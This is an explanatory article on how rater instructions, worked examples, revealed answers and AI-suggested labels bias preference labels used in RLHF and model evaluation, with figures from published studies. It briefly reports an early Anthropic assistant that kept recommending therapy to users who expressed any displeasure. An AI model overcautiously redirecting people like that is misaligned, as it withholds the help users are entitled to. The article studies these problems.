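# How leading instructions, revealed answers and comparison sets bias preference labels

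## How preference labels are collected and when they are contaminated

A preference label records a judgement that one response to a prompt is better than another. People called raters make these judgements, but increasingly an AI judge, a language model that compares responses, makes them instead. Developers train language models on preference labels, and evaluators count them to find which of two models people prefer. Both uses depend on how the labelling task is set up, because small choices in the setup can push raters towards one response for reasons unrelated to its quality.

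The main training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect people's preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses score well with the reward model. RLHF is now one part of a longer process that also includes fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. It is used mostly for style and for preferences that are hard to write down as a rule, where there is no answer key to check a rater's judgement against.

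### One label from start to finish

Suppose a user asks why leaves turn red in autumn, and a model produces two answers. Answer A explains it correctly in three sentences. Answer B gives the same explanation and adds three paragraphs on plant pigments. A rater reads both, along with written instructions that name the criterion, which is the quality the label should measure. Here the criterion is helpfulness, and the rater chooses A. The label is that choice, together with the prompt and the two answers.

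OpenAI's InstructGPT models are the standard example of how preference labels are collected and used in training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors. A contractor ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers used these pairs to fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. They then trained the language model to produce responses that scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

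A rater's preference for answer A affects users of the finished model through the reward model, which then scores answers like A slightly higher, even on prompts the rater never saw. Ouyang and colleagues state plainly that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022), researchers at Anthropic had crowdworkers talk to the model and pick one of two responses at each turn. The conversation continued from the response they picked, and they also marked how strongly they preferred it. The researchers discarded the comparisons with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally in training, whether the preference was firm or fairly lukewarm.

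The same kind of judgement gives a win rate, the share of comparisons that a system wins against stated opponents. In Ouyang's study, contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a handful of worked examples in its prompt in 71%. The same InstructGPT model had a lower win rate in the second case because its opponent was better. Public leaderboards also use this format. Lambert's chapter *Preference Data* gives the example of Arena, where visitors see answers from two models and vote for one or declare a tie.

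### The arithmetic of a preference

Developers usually connect labels to scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

In this formula, a and b are two responses to the same prompt, r(a) and r(b) are their scores, exp is the exponential function, and P(a beats b) is the probability that a rater picks a. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If a scores 0.5 higher than b, exp(−0.5) is about 0.61 and the probability is 1/1.61, or about 62%. A gap of 2 gives 88%. Adding ten to every score doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the gap between the scores.

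To fit the scores, developers penalise the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the rater's choice. If answer a scores 0.5 higher than answer b, the penalty is 0.47 when the rater picks a and 0.97 when the rater picks b. Over many labels, this training moves the scores towards the values that best reproduce how often raters chose each kind of answer. Bai and colleagues checked this on held-out labels and found that, for reward models trained on helpfulness labels alone, the predicted probabilities very nearly matched how often raters made those choices.

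They also convert reward to Elo points, the scale used to rank chess players and, in many rankings, models. A reward gap of 0.5 is about 87 Elo points. Reward, Elo and win rate all measure how often raters pick one response over another. If the labelling task inflates that rate, the error can affect both a model's training and its published score.

### Stating a criterion and leading the rater

Label contamination is a systematic shift in labels that the labelling design causes and the stated criterion does not justify. (Machine-learning researchers also use "contamination" for the leak of test questions into training data, which is a separate problem.) The definition includes the criterion because instructions are supposed to change labels. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first for most of the InstructGPT training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness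 first for the final evaluations. A contractor comparing a useful but slightly risky answer with a cautious one could rightly choose the useful answer in training and the cautious one in the evaluation, and neither label would be contaminated.

Now take three versions of an instruction for the two answers about leaves:

- Neutral: "Choose the response that is more helpful to the person who asked."
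- Prescriptive: "Choose the more helpful response. If both are correct, prefer the shorter answer."
- Leading: "Choose the response that is more helpful to the person who asked. As you read, note how the concise answer avoids padding."

The prescriptive version will raise the share of raters who choose A, as it should, because it adds a rule about length that anyone reading the instructions can see and object to. The leading version keeps the neutral version's criterion, but the word "padding" implies that B's extra paragraphs are worthless. Raters were supposed to judge that themselves, and a biology student might find those paragraphs the most helpful part. If A's share is 62% under the neutral wording and 70% under the leading one, and chance does not explain the gap, the eight-point difference is contamination.

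The prescriptive wording can also contaminate labels if the organisers later publish them as plain judgements of helpfulness without mentioning the rule about length. Whether a shift is legitimate depends on which criterion readers will think the label reflects.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two legitimate aims for annotation. In descriptive annotation, organisers ask raters to apply their own views, so the labels work like a survey. A researcher who studies how people differ over hate speech needs labels of this kind. In prescriptive annotation, every rater applies one view that the organisers have written down, which is what a platform needs to enforce its own content policy.

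To show the contrast, the researchers gave the same 200 Twitter posts to 60 annotators, split randomly into three groups of 20. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and had detailed guidelines. A control group answered the prescriptive question with only a one-sentence definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect), was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group. The researchers had deliberately chosen hard posts, on which earlier annotators had split two to one. A written standard can evidently bring people with different opinions to the same label, but it has to be detailed. The control group seems to have fallen back on its own views because its definition was so brief.

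Preference-labelling projects vary widely in how much guidance they give labellers. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, though they did tell them that "lying isn't helpful". Ouyang and colleagues gave labellers examples of helpful, truthful and harmless behaviour, and rules for trading one off against another.

A leading instruction spoils a survey of annotators' opinions because it suggests an opinion to them, and it also sets no rule that others could check. Röttger and colleagues see it as a strength of prescriptive guidelines that readers can identify and challenge the belief they encode. Bias introduced by an adjective is much harder to spot, and outsiders seldom get a chance to look for it. Lambert reports that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

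Rater instructions differ in how they treat length. The guidelines in *HelpSteer2* (2024), which accompany a dataset from NVIDIA, treat verbosity separately from helpfulness and describe both ends of it: a response that gets to the point, and one that is wordy or detailed. A rater can therefore record that an answer is long without marking it down. The InstructGPT instructions instead include "Not giving overly long or rambling answers" among their examples of helpful behaviour. This openly tells raters to count excess length against an answer, but "rambling" is also a judgement, and raters who have just read the word may judge more answers to be rambling.

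### Random error and honest disagreement

Many bad labels come from raters misreading, getting tired or clicking the wrong button, rather than from contamination. Suppose 62% of raters would choose A on a careful reading, and one label in ten then flips at random. A's share falls to about 60%. Random errors like these pull results towards 50% but do not reverse them. Contamination can reverse them because it shifts labels in one direction. If 46% of raters would choose A on a careful reading, a leading phrase that adds eight points gives A 54% and makes it the wrong winner. Hiring a thousand more raters under the same instructions would make the 54% estimate more precise without removing the bias.

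Raters also differ because they want different things. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, while researchers and crowdworkers at Anthropic agreed only about 63% of the time. We can't tell from either figure how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from different preferences.

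In a prescriptive task, disagreement between raters means that they misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines were inadequate. In a descriptive task, it may be what the organisers wanted to learn. High agreement doesn't guarantee good labels, because a leading instruction can make raters agree just as a good guideline can.

### Preferences that people construct while answering

*The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) argues that people often have no settled preference until they are asked for one. They form it as they answer, and the way the question is asked affects the result. The wording of a labeling task can therefore influence raters more than it would if they came to every pair with a settled preference.

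His main evidence is the preference reversal. In one experiment, players in a Las Vegas casino considered two bets. The safer bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The long shot offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. The experimenters also asked players for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the players who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Players tended to choose by the odds but set prices by the sums of money.

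Economists who suspected that preference reversals were an experimental artefact reran the experiments with stronger incentives and, as Slovic recounts, still found reversals. Later experimenters eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. A rater who judges each pair only once works without any of these conditions.

The 87% figure is for gambles and does not carry over to chatbot answers. Ghafouri and colleagues address preference data directly. They distinguish genuine preferences from preferences that raters construct on the spot, answers from raters who hold no view, and artefacts such as misreading. They also report that some raters contradicted themselves, including one who gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Their argument applies mainly to ambiguous and value-laden judgements, such as whether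 a response is politically neutral. They accept that where one response is clearly better, raters probably do have stable preferences and the ordinary assumptions of RLHF are reasonable.

That concession matters because a rater has little preference to construct when one answer is correct and the other is wrong. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a leading phrase worth 0.5 on the score scale raises the favoured answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 62% if the two answers are otherwise equal, but only from 95% to 97% if that answer was already ahead by 3. Real biases may not add to scores this simply, but they should have less room to affect labels as the difference in quality grows. *Preference construction and preference stability*, another contribution to the debate in psychology, argues that constructed preferences can also be stable.

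Pairs of closely matched responses are common enough to worry about, and better models should produce more of them. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were worse at picking the preferred response when both candidates scored highly. They thought this was partly because two good responses tend to have similar scores.

The design of a labelling task can bias preference labels in three ways. Instructions can favour one answer through their wording or examples. Organisers can reveal an answer, or teach raters over time which answer is expected. The choice of comparisons can also skew the results, through which responses a rater sees together and which pairings make up the whole dataset.

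## Leading wording and examples in rater instructions

An instruction can lead raters in less obvious ways than by calling extra paragraphs "padding". The question may be worded as if one response is better, or every worked example may favor the same kind of response. Readers of published evaluations can seldom check for this. In *This is a Problem, Don't You Agree?*, Schoch, Yang and Ji (2020) randomly sampled 81 conference papers on text generation from 2019 and 2020. Of the 51 that included human evaluation, only 8 reported the actual questions.

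They argue that unreported wording could hide three biases: framing that favours one system, participants' desire to give researchers the result they seem to want, and anchoring (the pull of something seen beforehand). Their article is an opinion paper with a literature survey, not an experiment on raters. They invented their examples of biased questions because researchers had published so few real ones. The 15.68% figure shows how rarely researchers publish their questions, but not how many of the unpublished questions were leading.

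### Six kinds of leading instruction

| What leads the rater | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A presupposed answer | "How much more helpful is response A than response B?" | "Which response is more helpful, or are they about equal?" |
| Positive or negative wording | "How accurate is this response?" | "Rate this response from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate)." |
| A statement to agree with | "This response is safe. Do you agree or disagree?" | "How safe or unsafe is this response?" |
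| Unequal emphasis | "Judge accuracy and tone. A warm tone is VERY IMPORTANT to our users." | "Judge accuracy and tone, and give them equal weight." |
| A stated purpose | "We want to confirm that our new model is clearer. Which response is clearer?" | "Which response is clearer?" |
| One-sided worked examples | Six worked comparisons, and the longer response wins all six | Six worked comparisons, and the longer response wins three, with a reason for each verdict |

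A question that presupposes its answer can decide the result by itself. Schoch and colleagues give the example "How much more fluent is sentence A versus sentence B?" A rater who finds B more fluent has to reject the question's premise before answering. If the options run from "slightly more" to "much more", that rater cannot record their opinion, and no response can favor B. Their neutral version asks how the two sentences compare in fluency.

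Unequal emphasis is harder to judge, because a developer may intend one criterion to count for more. If accuracy should outweigh tone, the instructions can include the rule "If the two conflict, choose the more accurate response." Every rater can apply that rule. If the instructions use capital letters instead, each rater has to guess how much accuracy to give up for warmth.

Putting too much weight on one criterion can skew the finished model's behaviour. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that, at an early stage of the project, Anthropic's models kept recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had optimised too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness, and they partly fixed the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts. The imbalance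 came from the data and the training rather than from emphatic wording in the instructions, but raters who overweight safety because of a heavy-handed instruction would push a reward model in the same direction.

### Positive wording and statements to agree with

People choose differently when told that a treatment has a 90% survival rate than when told that it has a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues cite this classic result and propose testing whether a preference is genuine by checking that it stays the same under equivalent wording. If a rater calls a response accurate under one question and inaccurate under the reversed question, the label depends more on the question than on the response.

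Bloem and Rahman (2024), in *What I say depends on how you ask*, measured such shifts in a survey of 3,931 people in Bangladesh. Respondents said whether they agreed with six statements about mobile banking, each with a positive and a negative version. For example, about half, chosen at random, saw "Mobile banking is easy to use", and the others saw "Mobile banking is hard to use". They counted agreement with a positive statement, or disagreement with a negative one, as a favourable answer. The positive version drew more favourable answers on all six topics, with gaps ranging from 7 percentage points on cost to 21 points on ease of use.

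One likely cause is that people tend to agree with whatever statement they see. Survey designers usually try to offset this by mixing positive and negative statements. Both groups in the experiment had three of each, but this did not solve the problem. When Bloem and Rahman combined the six answers into a single score by a standard method, the average for heads of households was slightly above zero in one group and clearly below zero in the other. They recommend randomising the wording across respondents instead, so researchers can see how far the results depend on it.

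These respondents were giving opinions about a service, not judging text. A rater who picks between two responses has no statement to agree with, so this bias should be weaker in pairwise comparisons than in tasks that ask raters to judge one response at a time. Even in rating tasks, a bias that raised every response's score equally would not change their ranking, but it would distort absolute figures, such as the percentage of a model's responses that raters consider safe.

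### Worked examples that people copy

Instructions often include examples because abstract criteria are hard to apply. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined what else people learn from these examples. They studied 14 datasets for testing language understanding, for which crowdworkers had written questions after reading instructions with about eight examples on average.

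The researchers read each dataset's instruction examples for repeated phrases of at least two words. They merged nearly identical phrases and called the most frequent one the dominant pattern. On average, 72.7% of a dataset's examples followed its dominant pattern. The same phrases appeared in 60.5% of the crowdworkers' questions.

In MC-TACO, a dataset about time, all three examples for the task on the duration of events began with "how long", and so did 87.6% of the workers' questions, although workers could have written "For how much time" or "What is the duration of". In Quoref, a dataset about working out who or what a text refers to, 36% of the examples asked for a name, compared with nearly 60% of the workers' questions. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions. Most of those five had a relatively large number of examples,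 so adding more examples of the same kind does not seem to reduce the copying.

Annotators may write "how long" simply because it is the natural way to ask about duration. Parmar and colleagues tested this by asking graduate students in language processing to write questions with and without the examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions when the students saw examples and 38% when they did not. For the name pattern in Quoref, the figures were 32% and 8%. The phrases were therefore partly natural, at least for duration, but the examples made them much more common. Because the test had only ten participants, it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

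The copied patterns also affected the models that learned from the data. On seven of the datasets, the researchers trained models only on questions that followed the pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. On six of those datasets, the smaller version of T5, a Google language model, had an average F1 (a standard accuracy score) of 52.6 on questions with the pattern and 44.0 on the rest. The larger version dropped less, from 54.5 to 50.0. With training on the full datasets, the gaps on those six shrank to 5.2 points for the smaller model and 1.4 for the larger one. BART, another model family, still had gaps of about 5 points at both sizes when trained on the full datasets.

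Results on the seventh dataset, a set of numerical questions called DROP, suggest that questions without the pattern are not simply harder. A model designed for numerical reasoning and trained only on questions with the pattern scored 75.7 on that kind and 31.8 on the others. After training on both kinds, the scores were 76.0 and 78.9, so the model could answer the other questions once it was trained on enough of them. A test set made up mostly of questions with the pattern would have hidden the weakness on the others.

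These workers wrote questions rather than choosing between responses, so the 60.5% figure does not measure how often raters copy the verdicts in their examples. The finding applies most directly when people write prompts or sample answers to train a model. A worker who sees three sample prompts about cooking may write another one about cooking, and the model will then get less practice on other topics.

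Only the mechanism carries over to comparisons. People look for regularities in examples and may treat an accidental one as part of the task. If the longer response wins all six worked comparisons, a rater can reasonably conclude that the organisers value length, even if each verdict had a different reason. Schoch and colleagues describe how this could happen unintentionally. A researcher who has spent months reading a model's output picks example sentences to illustrate "formal" style, and the ones that come to mind resemble the model's. Raters then judge that model and its competitor against examples that favour the model.

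Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a varied pool of examples, and checking for repeated phrases during data collection. Someone collecting preference labels could adapt this by counting how often the longer, more confident or more heavily formatted response is preferred in the instructions' example comparisons.

### Changing how people judge by changing the question

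Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, set out to steer people's preferences. Participants watched a vehicle move around a grid and compared pairs of short paths rather than text. The researchers first taught everyone that each move lost a point, a coin earned one, and reaching the destination earned fifty.

Two sensible people could disagree about which path is better. One might add up the points earned along the way, which the researchers call partial return, while the other might consider how far the driver's choices fell short of the best available ones, which they call regret. Winning a lottery is better than losing, for example, but buying the ticket may have been a bad decision either way. An algorithm that learns from preferences depends on an assumption about which rule people use. If it is built for people who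 add up points, but they are judging decisions, its inferences from their choices will be wrong.

The researchers tried three interventions, each with a control group:

- **Showing the numbers.** They displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it, without telling participants to use the figure. The groups had 39 people for partial return, 43 for regret and 42 controls.
- **Training.** They taught people to calculate one of the two quantities and use it when choosing, with ten people in each group.
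- **Changing the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which pointed to partial return, and a third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which pointed to regret. Each group had nine people.

The researchers measured the effect by checking how well each rule predicted people's choices, using the same kind of logarithmic penalty that developers use to fit reward models. Showing people the numbers and training them both moved choices significantly towards the intended rule, whether that was partial return or regret. Training did not always transfer to a new game with different scoring. Ten people who had learned to use partial return still followed it there, but ten who had learned regret did no better than the controls. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired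 them out.

Changing the question had a weaker effect. It moved choices significantly only towards partial return, and the shift was small. The regret question moved choices in the intended direction, but by too little to rule out chance. In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places and recruited ten people per group. Choices did not shift significantly towards either of the new target rules. One question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", significantly moved people towards regret, although the researchers had designed it to favour a different rule.

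Each group had only nine people. The statistical tests compared individual choices, about fifty per person, so a few unusual participants could have had a large influence. The experiment suggests that a few words can change how people choose, but the designer may not be able to predict the direction. The effect sizes also don't transfer to chatbot answers. The researchers note that most RLHF for language models treats a response as a single decision, in which case the two rules largely coincide.

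They also make a plausible case for steering raters. They want people to express their existing values in the form the algorithm is designed for, so that it learns those values correctly. In most of their comparisons, rewards learned from the steered choices led to near-optimal play more often than those learned from the controls' choices. The clearest exception was the group trained on partial return in the original game, whose choices gave comparatively poor results.

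The question "Which path reflects better decision-making?" specifies what the labels measure if the developer describes them that way, but the same labels would mislead anyone who received them as answers to "Which path do you prefer?" The case for steering raters is therefore strongest when the developer publishes the question and has tested its effect. The case is also easier to make for a game, where everyone can see the score, than for a response about politics or grief, where the developer cannot easily separate people's values from how they express them.

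### Guessing the result that researchers want

A statement of purpose can bias raters even if the question is neutral. Psychologists call cues about what a study is looking for "demand characteristics" and have worried since the 1960s that participants use them to be helpful. Schoch and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell and others in which participants knew that their interviewer had developed one of the systems they were comparing. The participants consistently reported preferring that system, even when it was worse.

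Schoch and colleagues imagine a similar problem in text evaluation. A researcher's model happens to end every sentence with a full stop, and the task description says that sentences ending in a full stop are more formal than those ending in an exclamation mark. Raters who notice this remark will favour that model. The example is not entirely clear-cut, because the remark is also an explicit rule and contaminates the result only if the researcher leaves it out of the published account.

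The strongest evidence against worrying too much about demand characteristics comes from a political science paper, *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments* (2018). Mummolo and Peterson repeated five well-known experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people and randomly told some of them what the researchers expected. In one experiment, participants chose between two news items from different outlets. Some read only the task, while others also read that the researchers expected people to prefer outlets friendly to their own party.

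Telling people the hypothesis did not make them confirm it, even when the researchers told one group to expect an effect in one direction and another group to expect the opposite. In the news experiment, participants did not favour the option that would support the hypothesis. This experiment is the most relevant to preference labels, because participants compared two options side by side and could easily see which one would support the hypothesis.

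Mummolo and Peterson offered some participants a bonus of $0.25 if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus increased the effect by 14 percentage points in an experiment on support for military action and by about 5 points in one on welfare, though the welfare result was borderline. The bonus had no detectable effect among participants from the survey company Qualtrics.

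Many participants, especially those from Qualtrics, could not identify the hypothesis they had read a few minutes earlier. The null results may therefore have a less reassuring explanation. The blog post *Hey, participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) suggests that people may resist demand effects only because they are not reading carefully. Economics experiments also point to modest effects, however. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) deliberately changed participants' beliefs about what the researchers wanted in 11 standard tasks and concluded that typical effects are probably modest. A later review, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson's *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with them.

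### Whether paid raters behave like survey participants

RLHF raters, like workers on Mechanical Turk, need clients to approve their work. The Mechanical Turk workers ignored what researchers hoped to find unless a bonus depended on it. This comparison suggests that a passing mention of a project's purpose may do little harm.

In other respects, raters seem more like the participants with a bonus. Survey participants read the hypothesis as background and had no duty to act on it, but raters are hired to follow instructions. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Bulletin 2025-110* (2025) describes AI data annotators as people who label data using guidelines tailored to each project. Raters who want to keep that work have a reason to find out what the client wants. Companies that screen raters against known answers strengthen that reason and also select for the careful reading that many survey participants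 lacked. Inattention should therefore protect preference labels less than it may have protected the surveys.

Raters may also change their answers because they know that an AI will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work by Treiman and others in which people sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach a system the norms they thought it should have. Someone who would enjoy a rude joke might still label the polite response as better. This motive differs from wanting to please the researchers, and a rater could act on it while ignoring every hint about the hoped-for result.

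On balance, paid raters probably respond to demand characteristics more than ordinary survey participants do, but the 14-point shift is a poor guide to how much more. It came from one political experiment with an explicit payment for the right result, and Mummolo and Peterson did not test professional raters. Organisers have better reason to worry about presupposed answers and one-sided examples, which can shift labels even when raters have no wish to please anyone. (An AI judge has no wages to protect, so the effect of wording on it needs separate evidence.)

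### Passages from real guidelines

*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a research paper on training models that handle images as well as text, publishes the exact wording of its instructions for scoring helpfulness from 0 to 3. Under a heading marked "IMPORTANT", raters are told to ignore safety and judge only the quality, clarity and completeness of the information. Despite the capitals, this is a clear specification, because the emphasis marks the limits of the criterion and does not favour either of two responses that differ in helpfulness. A dangerous but thorough answer can get a high score, as the researchers intended.

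Other passages are more troublesome because they conflict. The guidelines define a score of 0 as for responses that contribute nothing or are irrelevant, and a score of 1 as for those that offer some help but lack critical detail. Elsewhere, they assign a 0 to responses "lacking depth and detailed content". The short, correct answer about autumn leaves would deserve more than 0 by the definitions, but a rater could give it 0 for lack of depth. Some raters will follow the definitions, while others will follow the second passage and favour long answers. The rule about depth counts as a specification because it is written down, but it is a bad one because users of the dataset would not expect "helpfulness" to include a penalty for brevity. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 guidelines avoid this by scoring verbosity separately.

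The guidelines also include a remark that one of the scores above 0 "is rare for simple rejections". This is closer to leading, because it describes what other raters supposedly do and leaves open what this rater should do. Someone who thinks that a particular refusal was useful now has a reason to doubt that opinion. A rewrite could turn the remark into a rule:

- **Before:** "This rating is rare for simple rejections."
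- **After:** "Score a refusal above 0 only if it gives the user information they can act on."

The new version may produce just as many zeros, but it gives raters a reason for each one.

Commercial guidelines are harder to analyse because outsiders mostly know them through leaks. In April 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple Intelligence Raters Guidelines Leaked* described a document of about 170 pages, "Preference Ranking Guidelines", which an anonymous source had sent to another publication. Later that year, Politico reported on changes to guidelines used by Transperfect, a company that evaluates responses for Apple. 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes* relays the allegation that Apple changed its approach to politically sensitive subjects after Donald Trump's election.

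Politico reported, according to a summary in Particle News' *Apple disputes report of AI guideline changes tied to Trump's return*, that the March 2025 version of Apple's guidelines dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism" and added elections and vaccines to a list of sensitive topics. It also added a category, "Apple Brand Impacts", that required raters to treat prompts about Apple and its executives as sensitive. Apple and Transperfect both denied changing policy. AppleInsider's *Apple's AI training guideline update twisted into political conspiracy* defends Apple and notes that neither firm denied updating the guidelines regularly.

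The brand category could be an ordinary specification. A company may reasonably want its assistant to handle questions about its own products with care, and a rule about topics does not by itself favour one response. The category would become leading if the instructions were to choose the more accurate response about Apple, but the preferred response in every worked example was the more flattering one. Even without such examples, raters know who is paying and may guess which response the client would like. Readers need the exact instructions and examples to tell whether the category is leading, and Schoch and colleagues found that most published evaluations leave these out.

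Transperfect also told Politico that it had made more than 70 routine updates to its guidelines in a year. At that rate, labels from January and June may reflect different instructions even if the criterion keeps the same name. A developer who combines them needs to record which version of the guidelines each rater used. Otherwise, a change in them could look like a change in what people prefer.

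## Expected answers shown or taught to raters

Many labelling tasks show raters the answer that organisers expect, whereas wording and examples only hint at it. Someone comparing the two explanations of autumn leaves might first read a biologist's explanation, or see that an AI has already marked answer A as the winner. Other raters learn the expected answer over weeks, as organisers correct the choices they disagree with.

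A rater may follow a revealed answer because of anchoring, or because agreeing is usually less work than disagreeing. The rater may also trust the source, or worry that the client will reject work that differs from the expected answer. These reasons call for different fixes. For instance, making disagreement easier should help a tired rater, but not one who believes the AI knows better.

| What the rater sees | Example | Likely reason to follow it |
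|---|---|---|
| A reference answer | A biologist's three-sentence explanation appears above A and B | Anchoring on its content and length, and trust in the expert |
| A suggested or pre-filled label | The screen already highlights "A is better" | Saved effort and anchoring |
| An AI critique | A note claims that B gets a pigment wrong | Trust in the AI, and the effort of checking the claim |
| The name of the system | A heading above B names a famous model | Trust in the source, or dislike of it |
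| Feedback on test questions | The rater picks B and reads that the correct choice was A | Fear of rejection |

Experiments rarely isolate these reasons, so the last column is partly informed guesswork. The best evidence is on suggested labels, but it comes from tasks in which people classify text or check figures rather than choose between two responses.

### Reviewing an AI's suggestions

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The workers read excerpts from community conversations and ticked every theme that applied. Most of the experiment used 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about Covid-19 and vaccination, with 20 possible labels such as "Employers" and "Getting back to normal". Five people annotated each quote, and the researchers kept any label that at least three of the five had chosen.

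A control group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, had chosen for each quote:

- **Plain list.** The labels appeared under the quote as "Suggested tags".
- **Disclosed list.** The same list appeared as "Suggested tags from AI".
- **Highlighted labels.** The interface had already highlighted GPT-4's choices among the options.

Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had picked. With its suggestions on screen, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on the form. If the aided majorities kept every label that an unaided majority would have chosen, they also accepted roughly 70% to 80% of the GPT-4 labels that an unaided majority would have left out. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%.

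The suggestions also changed what a reader would learn from the conversations. In the control group's labels, "Basing decisions on data" was the least common of three personal motives for health decisions, with 4 of 200 quotes. In the labels from people who saw the plain list, it had 19 quotes and tied for second. A health department using those labels might reasonably decide to publish more statistics.

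Anchoring and trust are more plausible explanations for this result than saved effort or carelessness, although the experiment did not separate them. Annotators spent an average of 54 seconds on a quote without help and between 66 and 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though part of the extra time may have gone on a question that only the aided groups answered, about how useful the suggestions were. The aided groups were also no more likely to fail the questions that checked whether they understood the task.

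The shift does not prove that the aided labels were worse. With 20 options to consider, people probably overlook some themes, and GPT-4's suggestions may have reminded them of these. Annotators who saw suggestions reported more confidence in their answers, but this is weak evidence that their labels were accurate, because Schroeder and colleagues did not compare either set of labels with an expert's.

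### How a model can raise its own score

Aided labels cause a clearer problem when researchers use them to evaluate the model that made the suggestions. GPT-4's output had an average F1 score of 0.47 out of 1 when measured against the control group's labels, but 0.79 when measured against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The researchers repeated the test with Llama 3.1, a model from Meta, and its score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

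The increases varied by label. GPT-4's score on "Health Education & Support" rose from 0.20 to 0.76, while its score on discussions of life after the pandemic stayed at 0.81. Scores had the most room to rise where the model had originally disagreed with people, which is also where people's independent opinions matter most to an evaluation.

The same circularity could affect an evaluation of AI judges. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of responses and agrees with unaided raters on 60 of them. The organisers then show raters the judge's verdicts before they choose, and the raters adopt its verdict on 20 of the 40 pairs where they would have disagreed. The judge now agrees with them on 80 pairs and appears much more accurate, although none of its verdicts have changed.

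Y also benefits if the two judges make similar mistakes. Suppose Y shares X's verdict on 30 of the 40 disputed pairs, and the raters switch to X's verdict on half of those 30 and half of the other ten. Y gains 15 agreements from the 30 and loses 5 from the ten, where it had agreed with the raters. Its total rises to 70, so both judges look better than before, but X now leads Y by ten points when the two had been tied.

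If *a* is the share of pairs on which raters would agree with a system unaided, and *s* is the share of disagreements on which they give way, the system's measured agreement is:

a + s(1 − a)

With *s* at one half, a system that starts at 60% rises to 80%, but one that starts at 90% rises only to 95%. Showing raters the verdicts of the system they are evaluating would therefore inflate the weaker system's result more and hide much of the difference between the two.

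Language researchers found this pattern years before chatbots, when testing parsers, which are programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence. Researchers often make the answer key for these tests by having people correct a parser's output. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) compared such keys with one that people had made from scratch, using two parsers, Turbo and RBG, and 360 sentences from essays by learners of English. The scores below are the percentage of words for which a parser identified both the word it depends on and the grammatical relation between them.

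| How people made the answer key | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 82.3 | 82.1 |
| By correcting Turbo's output | 89.2 | 84.9 |
| By correcting RBG's output | 84.4 | 87.9 |

The parsers scored almost the same on the key that people had made from scratch, but each clearly outscored the other on the key that began with its own output. Each also scored higher on the other parser's key than on the one made from scratch, as judge Y does in the example above.

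Anchoring evidently affects even experienced annotators who are paying attention. The five annotators were MIT students with two months of training, and each had already annotated about 800 sentences. They did not know whether a person or a parser had produced the analysis they were correcting, so trust in software cannot explain the result. To discourage passive approval, the researchers also put a mark beside every word, and annotators had to delete the mark if they agreed with the whole entry.

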